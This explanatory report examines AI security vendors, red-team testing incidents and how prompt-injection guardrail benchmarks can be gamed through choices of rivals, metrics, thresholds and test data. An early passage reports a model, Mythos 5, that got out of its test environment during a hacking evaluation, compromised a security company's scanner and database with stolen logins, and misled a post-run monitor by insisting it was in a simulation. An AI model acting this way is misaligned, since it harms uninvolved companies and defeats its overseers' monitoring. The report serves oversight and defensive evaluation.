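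Irregular says it timed its own account out of respect for its clients' disclosure processes. Confidentiality is normal in this business, and a supplier that disclosed its clients' security problems without permission might soon lose them. But this confidentiality meant that for seven weeks the public could not tell that one error had affected four developers.

The incidents don't seem to have ruined Irregular's business. OpenAI and Anthropic said they looked forward to further work with the firm. On September 23, five days after Google's confirmation, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) covered its latest fundraising. This may reflect how much laboratories value its expertise, but it also suggests that the threat of losing customers is a weak deterrent against a testing firm's mistakes.

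Politicians directed some of their questions at the laboratories. In a letter, senators asked how Meta isolates its models during tests and who can authorise weaker safeguards (U.S. Senate, 2026). Meta had attributed the error to Irregular, but Meta had supplied the model.

### Changes after the incidents

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic describes several:

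- The environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the main test, the model itself searches for ways out of the environment, under close supervision and without internet access.
- The tester confirms that the exercise has a solution.
- The prompt lists which systems and actions are allowed. It gives boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making claims about the connection that could be wrong.
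- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, ends any run that breaks the rules, and alerts a person.

Irregular disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs. It is expanding manual review and setting up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. It plans to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone can register a matching website at any time. It also plans to document each test's setup with the client and to publish recommended practices for the industry.

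OpenAI said it would review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards in outside tests. UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring and controls on which sites a model can reach.

Most of these measures would have helped in at least one of the incidents. The network check takes the least effort and would have stopped all of Irregular's incidents. Monitoring is less reliable. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the past incidents, those that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. But another type, which reviews a model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor.

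Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so tests sealed off from it may underestimate what a model could do. A simulated internet would be safer than the real one, but it takes work to build and would leave things out.

An ordinary deployer faces a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose a red team sends 1,000 injected emails to a test copy of the shop's agent, and 5% of them each trigger a $400 refund. The shop gets a useful report if the refund tool is a dummy, but it pays out $20,000 if someone has accidentally connected the test copy to the live payment account. The shop could check for this before the test by having the agent refund one cent to a card the shop owns and confirming that no money moves.

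### Security tools as a way in

Security scanners can give attackers a way in because their job is to open untrusted files. One of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious package was a security company's scanner, which downloads new packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from that public source as safe to install. The package ran and sent back the company's login details. Mythos 5 had not chosen this company as a target, but it used the login details to enter the company's database.

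Security vendors have also left their own test systems exposed. Pentera's *When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2026) describes how several leading vendors put deliberately vulnerable training programs on the public internet, creating a route into the cloud systems of security vendors and Fortune 500 companies. Pentera sells security testing, so it benefits from publicising such mistakes, and its research did not concern AI guardrails. But the error was similar to Irregular's, because in both cases a company treated a system as harmless practice equipment when it was connected to real systems.

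An AI guardrail would be a valuable target for attackers. If the shop sends every customer email to an outside guardrail, a break-in at the supplier could expose names, addresses and orders from the shop and every other client. A red-team report is also sensitive, because it lists faults the shop may not have fixed yet and the steps to exploit them. The shop can limit the damage by removing payment details before it sends text to the guardrail, requiring the supplier to delete records after a short time, and giving testers invented customer data and passwords that expire when the test ends.

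## How does a vendor come to lead a benchmark?

A vendor can lead a benchmark by building a better product. It can also lead by choosing weak rivals, or a test, threshold or metric that favours its product, and every number it publishes can still be accurate. Training on material that resembles the test also helps, and sometimes a product comes first by luck.

### Choosing the rivals and the benchmarks

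In June 2025 the start-up Qualifire described its prompt-injection detector, Sentinel, as state of the art. *Sentinel* (Ivry and Nahum, 2025) compares the detector with one rival, ProtectAI v2, on four public benchmarks. The detector's F1 score averaged 0.938, and ProtectAI's averaged 0.709. Sentinel's lead was widest on the one benchmark Qualifire had made itself, but excluding that benchmark would reduce the average lead only from 0.23 to 0.20.

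The choice of rival detector mattered more. Liu later tested both detectors along with Prompt Guard 2, which Meta also released in 2025. The detection rates are measured with false alarms limited to 1%, and the last column uses each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | Ordinary text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% | 18.2% |
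| Sentinel v2 | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% | 17.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.1% |

Sentinel caught more attacks than ProtectAI v2 on all three benchmarks, as Qualifire's comparison suggests. But Prompt Guard 2 caught more than Sentinel on all three and almost never flagged ordinary text. The test is somewhat unfair to Sentinel because it uses the tool results that agents read, and Qualifire built Sentinel to check users' prompts.

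Adding a benchmark can also make a new version look better. Qualifire's table shows average F1 rising from 0.936 for Sentinel to 0.957 for Sentinel v2, although the text above it gives 0.964. Most of the gain came from a fifth benchmark that the first comparison had not used. On the original four, the average rose by less than 0.01, and v2 scored lower than Sentinel on two of them, including Qualifire's own.

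Test dates matter because vendors update their products. On Lakera's Prompt Injection Test (PINT), Lakera Guard leads with 98.1%, while Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scores 92.8% and Microsoft's Azure filter scores 84.3% (Lakera, 2024). Lakera tested Azure's filter in April 2024, its own in June 2024 and Amazon's in February 2025. These scores may be a poor guide to the versions a customer would get now.

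### Choosing the metric

GuardionAI's *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* ranks products by F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of harmless items flagged, and FN the number of attacks missed. GuardionAI's own product, ModernGuard, leads with 86.3%. Lakera Guard and three other rivals are listed in fifth to eighth place without scores.

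F1 depends heavily on the share of test items that are attacks. The published rates imply that attacks made up nearly 60% of GuardionAI's test. The last column below shows F1 recalculated for the shop's agent, assuming the same rates and 10 attacks among 10,000 items.

| Product | Attacks caught | Harmless items flagged | F1 in GuardionAI's test | F1 in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGuard | 84.6% | 16.3% | 86.3% | 1.0% |
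| Azure Prompt Shield | 27.9% | 2.4% | 43.0% | 2.2% |
| Google Model Armor | 10.7% | 4.7% | 18.7% | 0.4% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 5.7% | 0.3% | 10.8% | 2.8% |
| A filter that flags everything | 100% | 100% | About 74% | 0.2% |

A filter that flagged everything would have come second in GuardionAI's ranking. In the shop, ModernGuard would fall to third because of about 1,630 false alarms. Amazon's filter would move up to first, even though it would probably catch at most one of the ten attacks. The shop would learn more from the two rates than from F1.

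Gate AI, a filter that the company Constellation Network announced in May 2026, shows the same problem. The company advertises an F1 of 97.4% in *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026). About 73% of the test prompts were attacks, so a filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 84.4%.

Constellation Network also says that Gate AI catches about 95% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. That figure is calculated by pooling the attacks from all its test collections, so larger collections count more. The accompanying technical report, *Gate AI*, gives a rate of 92.7% when each collection counts equally.

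### Choosing the threshold

A vendor can raise its scores by choosing the best threshold separately for each benchmark. Customers can't do this, because they don't know in advance which messages are attacks. Gate AI's developers instead used one threshold for all 16 collections in their headline results.

Gate AI's developers used thresholds other than the advertised one to compare it with Lakera Guard. On ilion-bench, a collection with many role-playing prompts, Gate AI's F1 at the advertised threshold was 74.6%, below the 80.9% that other researchers had published for Lakera Guard. Lakera Guard's result came with false alarms on 29.5% of harmless prompts. When Gate AI's developers loosened their threshold to allow the same false-alarm rate, its F1 rose to 83.9%.

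Comparing tools at the same false-positive rate is fair, but Gate AI's 1% false-positive rate and its win over Lakera Guard on ilion-bench come from different settings, so a customer can't get both at once. The developers also chose the matching thresholds using the same prompts they then scored, which they acknowledge slightly overstates the results.

Constellation Network says Gate AI equals or beats Lakera Guard on every directly comparable benchmark. The comparison covers seven prompt collections, but only two allowed the products to be compared at the same false-positive rate. For three others, Lakera's rate was unavailable, so the developers assumed a rate of 1% for Gate AI. The last two contain only harmless prompts, so there were no attack-detection rates to compare.

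For other rivals, the technical report shows a matched comparison only if changing the threshold improves Gate AI's score. On one collection, this rule led to a comparison with Vigil, a free tool, which Gate AI beat by 30 points. Gate AI beat the best rival on that collection by 2.8 points.

A vendor also chooses its rivals' settings. Alice, which sells a guardrail called WonderFence, compared six filters on more than 28,000 prompts and ranked its own first with an F1 of 0.857. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) reports that Azure's filter caught 27.3% of attacks and flagged 2.8% of harmless prompts, almost the same as in GuardionAI's test. Amazon's filter caught 46.3% of attacks in Alice's test but only 5.7% in GuardionAI's, and its false-positive rate was 9.8% in Alice's test and 0.3% in GuardionAI's. Different sensitivity settings could explain this, since a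 more sensitive filter catches more attacks and also flags more harmless prompts, but the two tests used different prompts too.

According to the Gate AI report, Lakera achieved its advertised false-positive rate of 0.1–0.2% after tuning the filter for each customer, so a company using the default settings should not expect the same rate.

### Choosing the harmless examples

A detector can have an excellent F1 score and still block many honest users. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) trained a detector that scored above 0.98 on test prompts like those in its training data. The detector then wrongly blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related topics. These prompts were chosen from public collections to provoke false alarms, so the rate in ordinary traffic would be lower.

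Shire and Kim also tried training their detectors on a larger number of harmless prompts that looked like attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts they had prepared themselves, but many remained on the prompts from public collections. A vendor that writes both its training examples and its test examples could therefore wrongly believe it had solved the problem.

Academic researchers face some of the same choices when they test their own systems. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a defence that uses language models to compare each prompt and answer with records of known jailbreaks. In the main example, the defence detected 93.9% of jailbreaks, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4, the best of three rivals.

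| System | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.1% |
| PromptGuard | 0.6% |
| GuardrailAgent | 1.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 2.2% |

GuardrailAgent raised 16 times as many false alarms as Llama Guard 4. The researchers ran the competing tools at their default settings, and Llama Guard 4 might have caught more jailbreaks if they had let it flag 1.6% of harmless prompts, as GuardrailAgent did.

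All four rates are low partly because the harmless prompts were easy. ChatGPT-5 wrote them, mostly in response to "Please generate 10 legal and unharmful prompts." One example is a request to compare renewable and non-renewable energy. Real customers sometimes write messages that look much more suspicious, for example when they paste a scam email and ask whether the shop sent it.

GuardrailAgent is also slow, taking 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and another 3.6 seconds to check the answer. At $0.006 per prompt, checking the shop's 100,000 emails would cost about $600 a month, compared with $30 for Amazon's content filter. A ranking by detection rate or F1 doesn't reflect this difference.

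### Deciding what counts as an attack

Someone has to label each test item as an attack or as harmless, and the labels can be doubtful. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome because it resembled an entry in a public collection of jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues quote parts of that entry, and those parts contain only a request for an adventure trip within a budget, with advice on safety and travel gear. If a test labeled such an entry as an attack, a detector that correctly let it through would lose points.

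Testers also decide whether an attack has to work before it counts. Many jailbreaks in a collection may no longer fool a given model, and detecting those prevents nothing. When Chang and colleagues counted only the jailbreaks that got an unsafe answer from one of their target models, GuardrailAgent's detection rate fell from 93.9% to 88.5% and Llama Guard 4's fell from 72.0% to 64.8%, so GuardrailAgent kept its lead. An automated judge decided which answers were unsafe, so its errors would affect these figures.

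### Testing on familiar material

Developers usually keep part of their data out of training and use it to test the detector. Qualifire did this with Sentinel, which scored 98.7% accuracy on what the company called an unseen test set. But the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. If nearly every harmless prompt comes from one source and nearly every attack from another, a detector can do well by learning each source's style.

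*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this can inflate results. Fomin, who works at the AI security company Zenity, trained detectors on 18 datasets. One detector had an AUC of 0.996 in the usual kind of test, which holds back some prompts from every dataset. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. When Fomin held back a whole dataset at a time, AUC fell to 0.912, so the detector ranked about one pair in 11 wrongly instead of one in 250.

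Gate AI's headline results come from the usual kind of test. Its developers trained it on some of the prompts in the 16 collections and tested it on the rest, then rotated the groups until they had tested it on every prompt. When they instead retrained its final stage with one whole collection left out at a time, F1 fell from 97.4% to 94.6%. The drop is modest, and Constellation Network deserves credit for publishing it. But most of the rivals' scores came from other publications, and those rivals had probably not trained on all the same collections.

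Liu's tests did not include Gate AI. Even an independent test of the detector described in the technical report would not fully show how the product performs, because the company trains the version it sells on additional internal data.

GuardrailAgent had a similar advantage. Before the test, its developers gave it summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks, including papers on several of the attack methods in the test. Its records also included prompts made with some of those methods. This design is reasonable because a real guardrail should know about published attacks, but the result is weaker evidence of how well it would detect unpublished ones. On a collection of jailbreaks gathered from real users, GuardrailAgent detected 87.5%, compared with 54.0% for Llama Guard 4.

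Test material that is already familiar to a tool can mislead outside testers too, as it did when PIGuard succeeded on BIPIA in Mozilla.ai's comparison. Washington University in St. Louis then published *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*, which publicised PIGuard's first place.

### Coming first by chance

Suppose five products are equally good, and six benchmarks rank them independently and at random. A given product has a 20% chance of leading each benchmark, so its chance of leading at least one is

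1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74, or 74%

On average, between three and four of the five vendors could truthfully advertise a first place. If each benchmark reported three metrics with independent rankings, a given product's chance of ranking first at least once would rise to 1 − 0.8¹⁸, or about 98%.

Real rankings are not fully independent. If all six benchmarks always ranked vendors in the same order, a vendor's chance of leading at least one would be only 20%. Liu found little agreement between detection rankings, so the true chance may well be closer to the figure for independent rankings. A buyer who sees one first place should ask how many benchmarks the vendor tried.

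Gate AI's developers could rank it against other systems on 15 collections, with between two and 27 rivals on each. It came first on eight. If all the systems had been equally good, it would have led on about two, so luck is a poor explanation for its results. Either Gate AI is a better detector than most, or training on the same collections gave it an advantage, or both.

The eight first places also distract from the other results. Constellation Network mentions three second places and one third place, and says that on the remaining benchmarks Gate AI either had no comparable rival or was within statistical noise of the leader. The technical report lists it as fourth, fifth and seventh on three of those. Where it came fifth, it trailed the leader by 4.6 points on 317 prompts, probably too much to be noise. It came seventh of 16 on BIPIA, whose emails with planted instructions are closer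 to the shop's inbox than most of the other collections.

### Test results as advertising

Companies that sell testing or guardrails can also attract customers by publishing other companies' failures. A report on a newly released model is especially useful for this because people are already reading about the model and deciding whether to use it. Lakera has published risk reports on individual models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to Plushcap, a website that tracks companies' online content.

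In a typical example, published on November 25, 2026, Alice tested 14 image-generation models with 1,510 prompts designed to provoke unsafe images. Its website announced that "half of all outputs were unsafe." Alice promotes the test in a list, next to Johnston's summary of its guardrail comparison. The list also includes a paper on how attackers break customer-service agents and how Alice's product, WonderSuite, "closes the gap."

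Like the success rates in Gray Swan's competition, this figure does not apply to ordinary users' requests. It also depends on whether refusals count as outputs. Suppose one model refuses 900 of 1,000 prompts and makes 50 unsafe images from the other 100, while another refuses none and makes 500 unsafe images. If refusals don't count, both score 50%, although the second made ten times as many unsafe images.

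Such a test can still be useful. Alice warns that high refusal rates can hide unsafe images, which a buyer who looked only at refusals would miss. But a company that sells protection gains more from alarming results than reassuring ones, so it has a reason to choose difficult prompts and publish its worst findings first. GuardionAI's *Agent Security Benchmark* describes the company's tests of models and guardrails as "independent". The tests may be independent of the models' developers, but GuardionAI sells a guardrail and so has a commercial interest in the results.

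### The case for vendor-made benchmarks

Vendors see attacks that academic researchers don't. Lakera runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a language model, and keeps its own database of prompt injections. PINT's 3,007 English test items combine material from these sources with public attacks, real chat messages, public documents and harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Lakera says the mix of harmful and harmless items closely matches what it sees in real use. If so, PINT avoids part of the problem with GuardionAI's F1 scores.

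Lakera also keeps the test items private, so other vendors can't easily train on them. It says it will never train Lakera Guard directly on any PINT item, even if a customer submits one. Rivals can ask Lakera to test their products, and researchers can request access to the data.

The disadvantage is that most buyers can't inspect the items or the labels. Lakera's promise also covers only the exact items, so Lakera Guard may have been trained on other attacks from the same database or game. That could give it an advantage over rivals that weren't trained on such material.

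Results from outside Lakera are less favorable. Lakera Guard raised many false alarms in Waibl and colleagues' test. Constellation Network cites published false-positive rates of 12.4% and 17.4% on two other sets of harmless prompts and describes the sources as independent. But both figures come from the academic paper that introduced PIGuard, so they too come from developers comparing a rival's detector with their own.

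A vendor can publish its test items. Guardrails AI's *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* advertises a comparison whose dataset and code are open. Outsiders can look for wrong labels and repeat the test, but other vendors can train on the items, which makes later scores less informative.

### Shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark takes some of these choices away from vendors. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench, which combines 40 existing datasets. The *GuardBench Leaderboard* compares guardrail models from several developers, including Google and Meta, on the same material. Its main English set has more than 30,000 prompts. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, runs the AILuminate benchmark and keeps some of its prompts private. AILuminate mainly grades how AI models answer hazardous prompts, so its results would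 not show the shop which filter to buy.

Vendors still advertise their rankings on shared benchmarks. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on GuardBench. This is stronger evidence than a win on IBM's own test, because IBM did not choose the prompts or the rivals. However, a company that enters several models has more chances to come first. If one company entered six of 20 equally good models, it would have a 30% chance of coming first, compared with 5% for a company with one entry.

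Developers can also train on the public datasets that make up a shared benchmark. The organiser could replace some items with private ones and update them regularly. Several vendors could contribute recent attacks from real use, as long as the organiser left each vendor's items out of the results for that vendor's products.

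## What rewards exaggerated claims, and what restrains them?

Vendors can profit from exaggerated claims because customers rarely find out whether a guardrail or a red-team test prevented an incident. Managers, investors and analyst firms also have reasons to favour products that look good. Regulators have acted against false accuracy claims for other AI products, but some vendors' licence terms restrict what customers can publish and leave customers with most of the losses. Independent tests have exposed weak security products, though vendors soon began advertising the results selectively.

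### Why a quiet year proves little

Suppose the shop buys a guardrail and has no serious incident for a year. The guardrail may have worked, or no capable attacker may have tried. If the yearly risk is 4% with a useless product and 2.4% with a good one, and the shop initially gave the product a 50% chance of being good, a quiet year should raise that only to

0.976 / (0.976 + 0.960) ≈ 50.4%

Ten years without an incident would raise it to about 54%, and an incident in the first year would lower it only to 37.5%.

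*The Market for Silver Bullets* (Grigg, 2008) compares security products to a burglar alarm. The owner can check that the alarm switches on, but not that it reduces burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it would help only if the burglar were honest, skilled and typical of other burglars. Red-teaming has the same limits, and real attackers look for the gaps the red team missed.

Grigg also gives a formula for what a product is worth:

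b = Cp(S + s − sS)

C is the cost of an incident and p is its probability. The product reduces the cost by a share S and the probability by a share s. Suppose a data leak would cost the shop $100,000 and has a 4% chance of happening each year. A product that cut the cost by 10% and the probability by 40% would be worth $1,840 a year. If it cut only the cost, it would be worth $400. But the shop has no reliable way to learn S or s.

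The shop hears about false alarms because customers complain when a filter blocks their messages, but it may not notice missed attacks. This gives vendors a reason to choose default settings that rarely interrupt anyone, even if more attacks get through.

### Lemons or silver bullets?

The economist George Akerlof described markets in which sellers know a product's quality and buyers don't. In his example, used-car buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so both sell for the same price, and owners of good cars have little reason to sell.

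The same could happen with guardrails. Suppose half of them would save the shop $2,000 a year, the other half would save it nothing, and only the sellers know which are which. The shop should pay no more than the average, $1,000. If a good guardrail costs $1,200 a year to supply, its maker will leave the market, and only useless products will remain. Akerlof expected guarantees, brand names and certification to develop in response.

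Grigg argues that security is a different kind of market because sellers don't necessarily know more than buyers. Neither can tell in advance what will stop an attacker who adapts. Grigg calls products sold under these conditions "silver bullets".

Grigg acknowledged that the evidence for this was anecdotal. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation*, a 2010 post on the blog Financial Cryptography, discussed Forrester research commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA. Nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. This suggests that buyers don't know what works, but it doesn't show whether sellers do.

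Akerlof's and Grigg's theories each fit part of the market for AI guardrails. Akerlof's describes sellers' private knowledge well, such as which benchmarks they lost, what data they trained on and how many customers use blocking mode. Constellation Network, for example, knew that Gate AI had come seventh on BIPIA when it advertised eight first places. Grigg's theory is a better fit for the question of how many incidents a product prevents, because without the trials described earlier, sellers know little more about this than their customers do.

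Vendors could publish their full test results now, which would help customers compare detection rates and false alarms. But nobody can publish how many incidents the tools prevent until someone measures it.

In the meantime, buyers rely on signals. Grigg draws on the economist Michael Spence, who studied how employers use education to judge applicants they know little about. A qualification separates good applicants from bad ones only if good applicants can get it more easily. A benchmark win is a poor signal by this standard, because a weak product can win if its maker picks a suitable benchmark.

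### What managers and investors gain

A security manager may care more about avoiding blame than about preventing losses. Grigg divides the cost of a breach into the direct loss and the damage from bad publicity, which can be much larger. After a breach, competitors protect themselves by pointing to something the victim failed to do.

Grigg argues that "best practices" emerge when companies buy the same products to avoid blame. Suppose three companies each use a different guardrail. If one suffers a breach, the other two can say it chose the wrong product. Each can avoid this by buying whatever the others have, until all three own the same set. Grigg also argues that companies rarely drop a product from the set, even after wide criticism.

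This is a theory, not a finding about AI buyers, but it explains why a well-known supplier can beat one with a better product. If the shop's agent leaks customer records, its head of security can more easily defend buying from Microsoft than from an unknown start-up. A first-place benchmark result also helps the head of security justify the choice to the board.

Grigg suggests that disclosure can weaken these incentives. Companies used to hide most breaches. After California required them to notify the people whose identity data they had lost, far more breaches became public, and outsiders could learn from them.

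Investors also have reason to reward a convincing story. OpenAI bought Promptfoo two years after its founding, and large security companies have bought many other young firms. A start-up's investors can therefore profit before anyone has had time to measure whether its product reduces incidents. But they risk losing money if a large customer or a buyer's engineers find that the product doesn't work.

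Some customers also invest in their vendors. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company whose AI drafts clinical notes, raised $25 million shortly before it settled with the state over its accuracy claims. Two health systems were among the investors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A hospital that owns part of its supplier may get better access to performance data, but it also has a financial reason to want the product to succeed.

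### The comparison that Microsoft distributes

Microsoft's marketing site carries a report that compares AI security products and names Microsoft as a leader. The analyst firm KuppingerCole produced it. Care (2025), in *Generative AI Defense*, rated nine vendors in three categories and then combined the ratings:

| Rating | Main basis | Leaders among the nine vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Presence and completeness of required features | 7 |
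| Innovation | New features and technical approaches | 8 |
| Market | Customers, geographic reach, partners and finances | 5 |
| Overall | The three ratings combined | 4 |

Each of the nine vendors was a leader in at least one category, so all of them could advertise a leading position. None received the lowest grade, "follower", in any category.

Care says the ratings rest on KuppingerCole's research and its analysis of vendors' responses. Most of the product rating depends on which features a vendor offers, so filters that catch 5% and 95% of injected emails both count as having prompt-injection detection. The market rating helps the shop judge whether a supplier is likely to survive, but it also rewards companies for already being large.

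A buyer who saw only the rankings would miss the report's warnings. Care found that vendors' claims about working with other security software were often inaccurate, and that most products gave little protection against indirect prompt injection and multi-step attacks. Care recommends a trial before any purchase, and about 80% of sales to large organisations already follow one. Trials give customers a chance to catch false alarms and installation problems, but a short trial is less likely to include a determined attacker.

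Analyst firms commonly sell advice to the vendors they rate, along with the right to distribute favourable reports. Even if payment never affects a rating, a vendor will usually circulate only the reports in which it did well, so a buyer who collects reports from vendors' websites will see mostly favourable ratings.

### Enforcement against false accuracy claims

US regulators have used ordinary consumer-protection law against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. The table shows five cases. The companies settled, so the evidence column describes what the authorities alleged.

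| Company | Claim | Evidence against it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies (2024) | Fewer than one severe error per 100,000 | A state investigation found the figure "likely inaccurate" | Explain its metrics or have an auditor support them |
| Evolv (2024) | Scanners detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | Missed weapons and frequent false alarms in schools | No unsupported claims; some schools could cancel contracts |
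| Workado (2025) | 98% accuracy in detecting AI-written text | About 53% on non-academic text | Have evidence for claims and publish a description of it |
| Air AI (2026) | Buyers were likely to earn substantial income | The company lacked support for its claims | $18 million judgment and a ban on selling business opportunities |
| Three sellers of "Active Listening" (2026 review) | Advertisements targeted from conversations near smart devices | The service resold email lists and used no voice data | $930,000 in total and a ban on similar claims |

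Texas brought the Pieces case. The error rate counted "severe hallucinations", meaning seriously incorrect or misleading output. To support a rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independent, randomly chosen summaries with no severe error. At five minutes each, checking them would have taken 25,000 hours. The company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, which was enough to sample from, but having people check that many would have been expensive.

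Pieces' settlement with Texas required it to either explain its metrics clearly or have an outside auditor support them, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces also had to tell customers about known risks and any payments to people who endorsed its products. The state would monitor compliance periodically, according to Rangel (2024) in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*.

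Pieces paid no penalty and denied that its figures were wrong. It told HIPAA Journal that its agreement with Texas would end after five years and that the state could rescind it after one. The case forced the company to explain its number but did not publicly establish the correct one.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought the case against Evolv, whose scanners were in more than 800 schools. In October 2022, one scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone used to stab a student. School officials then raised the system's sensitivity, which led to a 50% false alarm rate, according to the FTC. Evolv faced the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms that a guardrail vendor faces.

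According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, a later trial of the scanners in the New York subway recorded 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns in 2,749 scans. If the scanners flagged all 12 knives, only about one alert in 11 was correct.

Workado's product was the closest parallel to an AI guardrail because it was also a text classifier. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the developers had trained or adjusted the model to classify academic writing, but customers mostly submitted marketing text. PIGuard similarly did well on BIPIA but badly on the tool results that agents read. If a vendor advertised "95% detection" to companies running agents based only on a test like BIPIA, it could face a similar complaint.

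The Workado order requires no payment, but it lasts 20 years, and the company must post a description of its evidence within a day of making a new claim. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation of a final order.

The FTC has since become more selective. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the agency cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that customers could have used to write fake reviews. The FTC now objects to restricting a tool merely because someone might misuse it, but it still pursues false claims about what a tool does. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which a company could break the law by misrepresenting how likely its AI is to produce inaccurate answers.

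None of the cases in DiResta's review involves a guardrail or red-teaming vendor. The law could apply to such vendors, since Pieces and Evolv, like them, sold to organisations. But it is easier to prove that a statement is false than that it is misleading because it is selective. If a vendor truthfully reports first place on eight benchmarks, a regulator would have to show that customers took the claim to mean something more.

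### Contracts that keep test results private

Customers could warn each other about weak products if their contracts let them. HiddenLayer's *End User License Agreement* (2026) treats the results of any test a customer runs with its software as HiddenLayer's confidential information. A customer that measured a 10% false-positive rate on its own emails would need permission to publish the figure.

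HiddenLayer's newer *Master Terms* (2026) define confidential information without mentioning test results, so a customer's freedom to disclose them may depend on which contract it signed. The newer terms also let HiddenLayer use customers' names and logos in its marketing. If a customer agrees to a case study, HiddenLayer has the final say over the text.

Mindgard's *Master Services Agreement* (2026) gives Mindgard ownership of red-team findings and bars customers from showing them, or even a summary, to outsiders without its consent. Customers may still share findings when the law requires it or with people who need them to make repairs. A customer would normally have to ask Mindgard before showing its report to an insurer or one of its own business customers.

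Ordinary security companies have used similar terms. Palo Alto Networks' *End User Agreement* (2018) restricted the publication of benchmark, performance and comparison tests, and an undated licence from the company has much the same wording. It is unclear whether the restriction applies to Prisma AIRS, the company's current AI security product.

Vendors have some good reasons for these terms. A customer may set up a product badly and then publish an unfair result, and a red-team report could help attackers if the customer hasn't fixed the faults. A general ban on publishing avoids these problems but also hides fair results. A contract could address both problems more narrowly by giving the vendor 30 days to reply and letting the customer leave out the details of unfixed attacks.

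Such bans don't always survive in court. In 2003 a New York court ruled against Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, for telling customers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without permission. The court found the wording deceptive but did not make every contract that restricts testing illegal.

### Who pays when a guardrail fails

A warranty could be a more useful signal than a benchmark because paying for failures costs the maker of a weak product more. Suppose a vendor promises $50,000 after any serious incident. At a yearly risk of 4%, the warranty would cost the vendor an average of $2,000 per customer each year if its product did nothing, but $1,200 if the product reduced the risk to 2.4%.

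HiddenLayer's warranty is much narrower. The company promises that its software will substantially match its documentation, and both contracts exclude marketing material from "documentation". An advertised detection rate is therefore covered only if it also appears in the technical documents or the order. The licence agreement limits the remedy for a breach of warranty to repairing or replacing the software.

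In its *Master Terms*, HiddenLayer says it does not guarantee that its products will detect or prevent all attacks, which is reasonable for any filter. It generally caps its liability at 12 months of fees, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits.

Suppose the shop pays $20,000 a year for the product, and an email containing a prompt injection gets through and causes a leak that costs $500,000. The shop could usually recover no more than $20,000, and only if it could show that HiddenLayer had broken the contract. That would be difficult, because under the terms, malicious text sent through the shop's systems counts as the shop's own content and is the shop's responsibility. HiddenLayer has no obligation to filter such text unless the order or product terms say otherwise.

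Mindgard promises only reasonable commercial efforts in performing its service, so missing a serious fault would not by itself break that promise.

These limits are common in business software, and there are arguments for them. A vendor that charges $20,000 can't easily cover a $500,000 loss, and the size of the loss depends partly on what the customer lets its agent do. A shop guaranteed full compensation would also have less reason to limit refunds. A smaller fixed payment would avoid most of these problems while still giving the vendor something to lose.

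### What earlier product tests changed

Antivirus testing shows that outside testers can restrain vendors. In 1998 the magazine *Virus Bulletin* introduced the VB100 award for products that detected every virus on a list of viruses known to be spreading and raised no false alarms on a set of clean files, so a vendor could no longer win by flagging everything. But vendors knew the list and could make sure their products detected every virus on it, so passing was weak evidence that a product would detect new viruses.

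Laboratories also caught vendors gaming the tests. In 2015, *Virus Bulletin* and two testing laboratories, AV-Comparatives and AV-TEST, found that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had submitted products with another company's detection engine, Bitdefender, turned on, although it was off by default for most Qihoo users. The testers withdrew Qihoo's awards for that year. To catch a similar trick with AI guardrails, a tester would need to buy the product as an ordinary customer and compare it with the version the vendor supplied.

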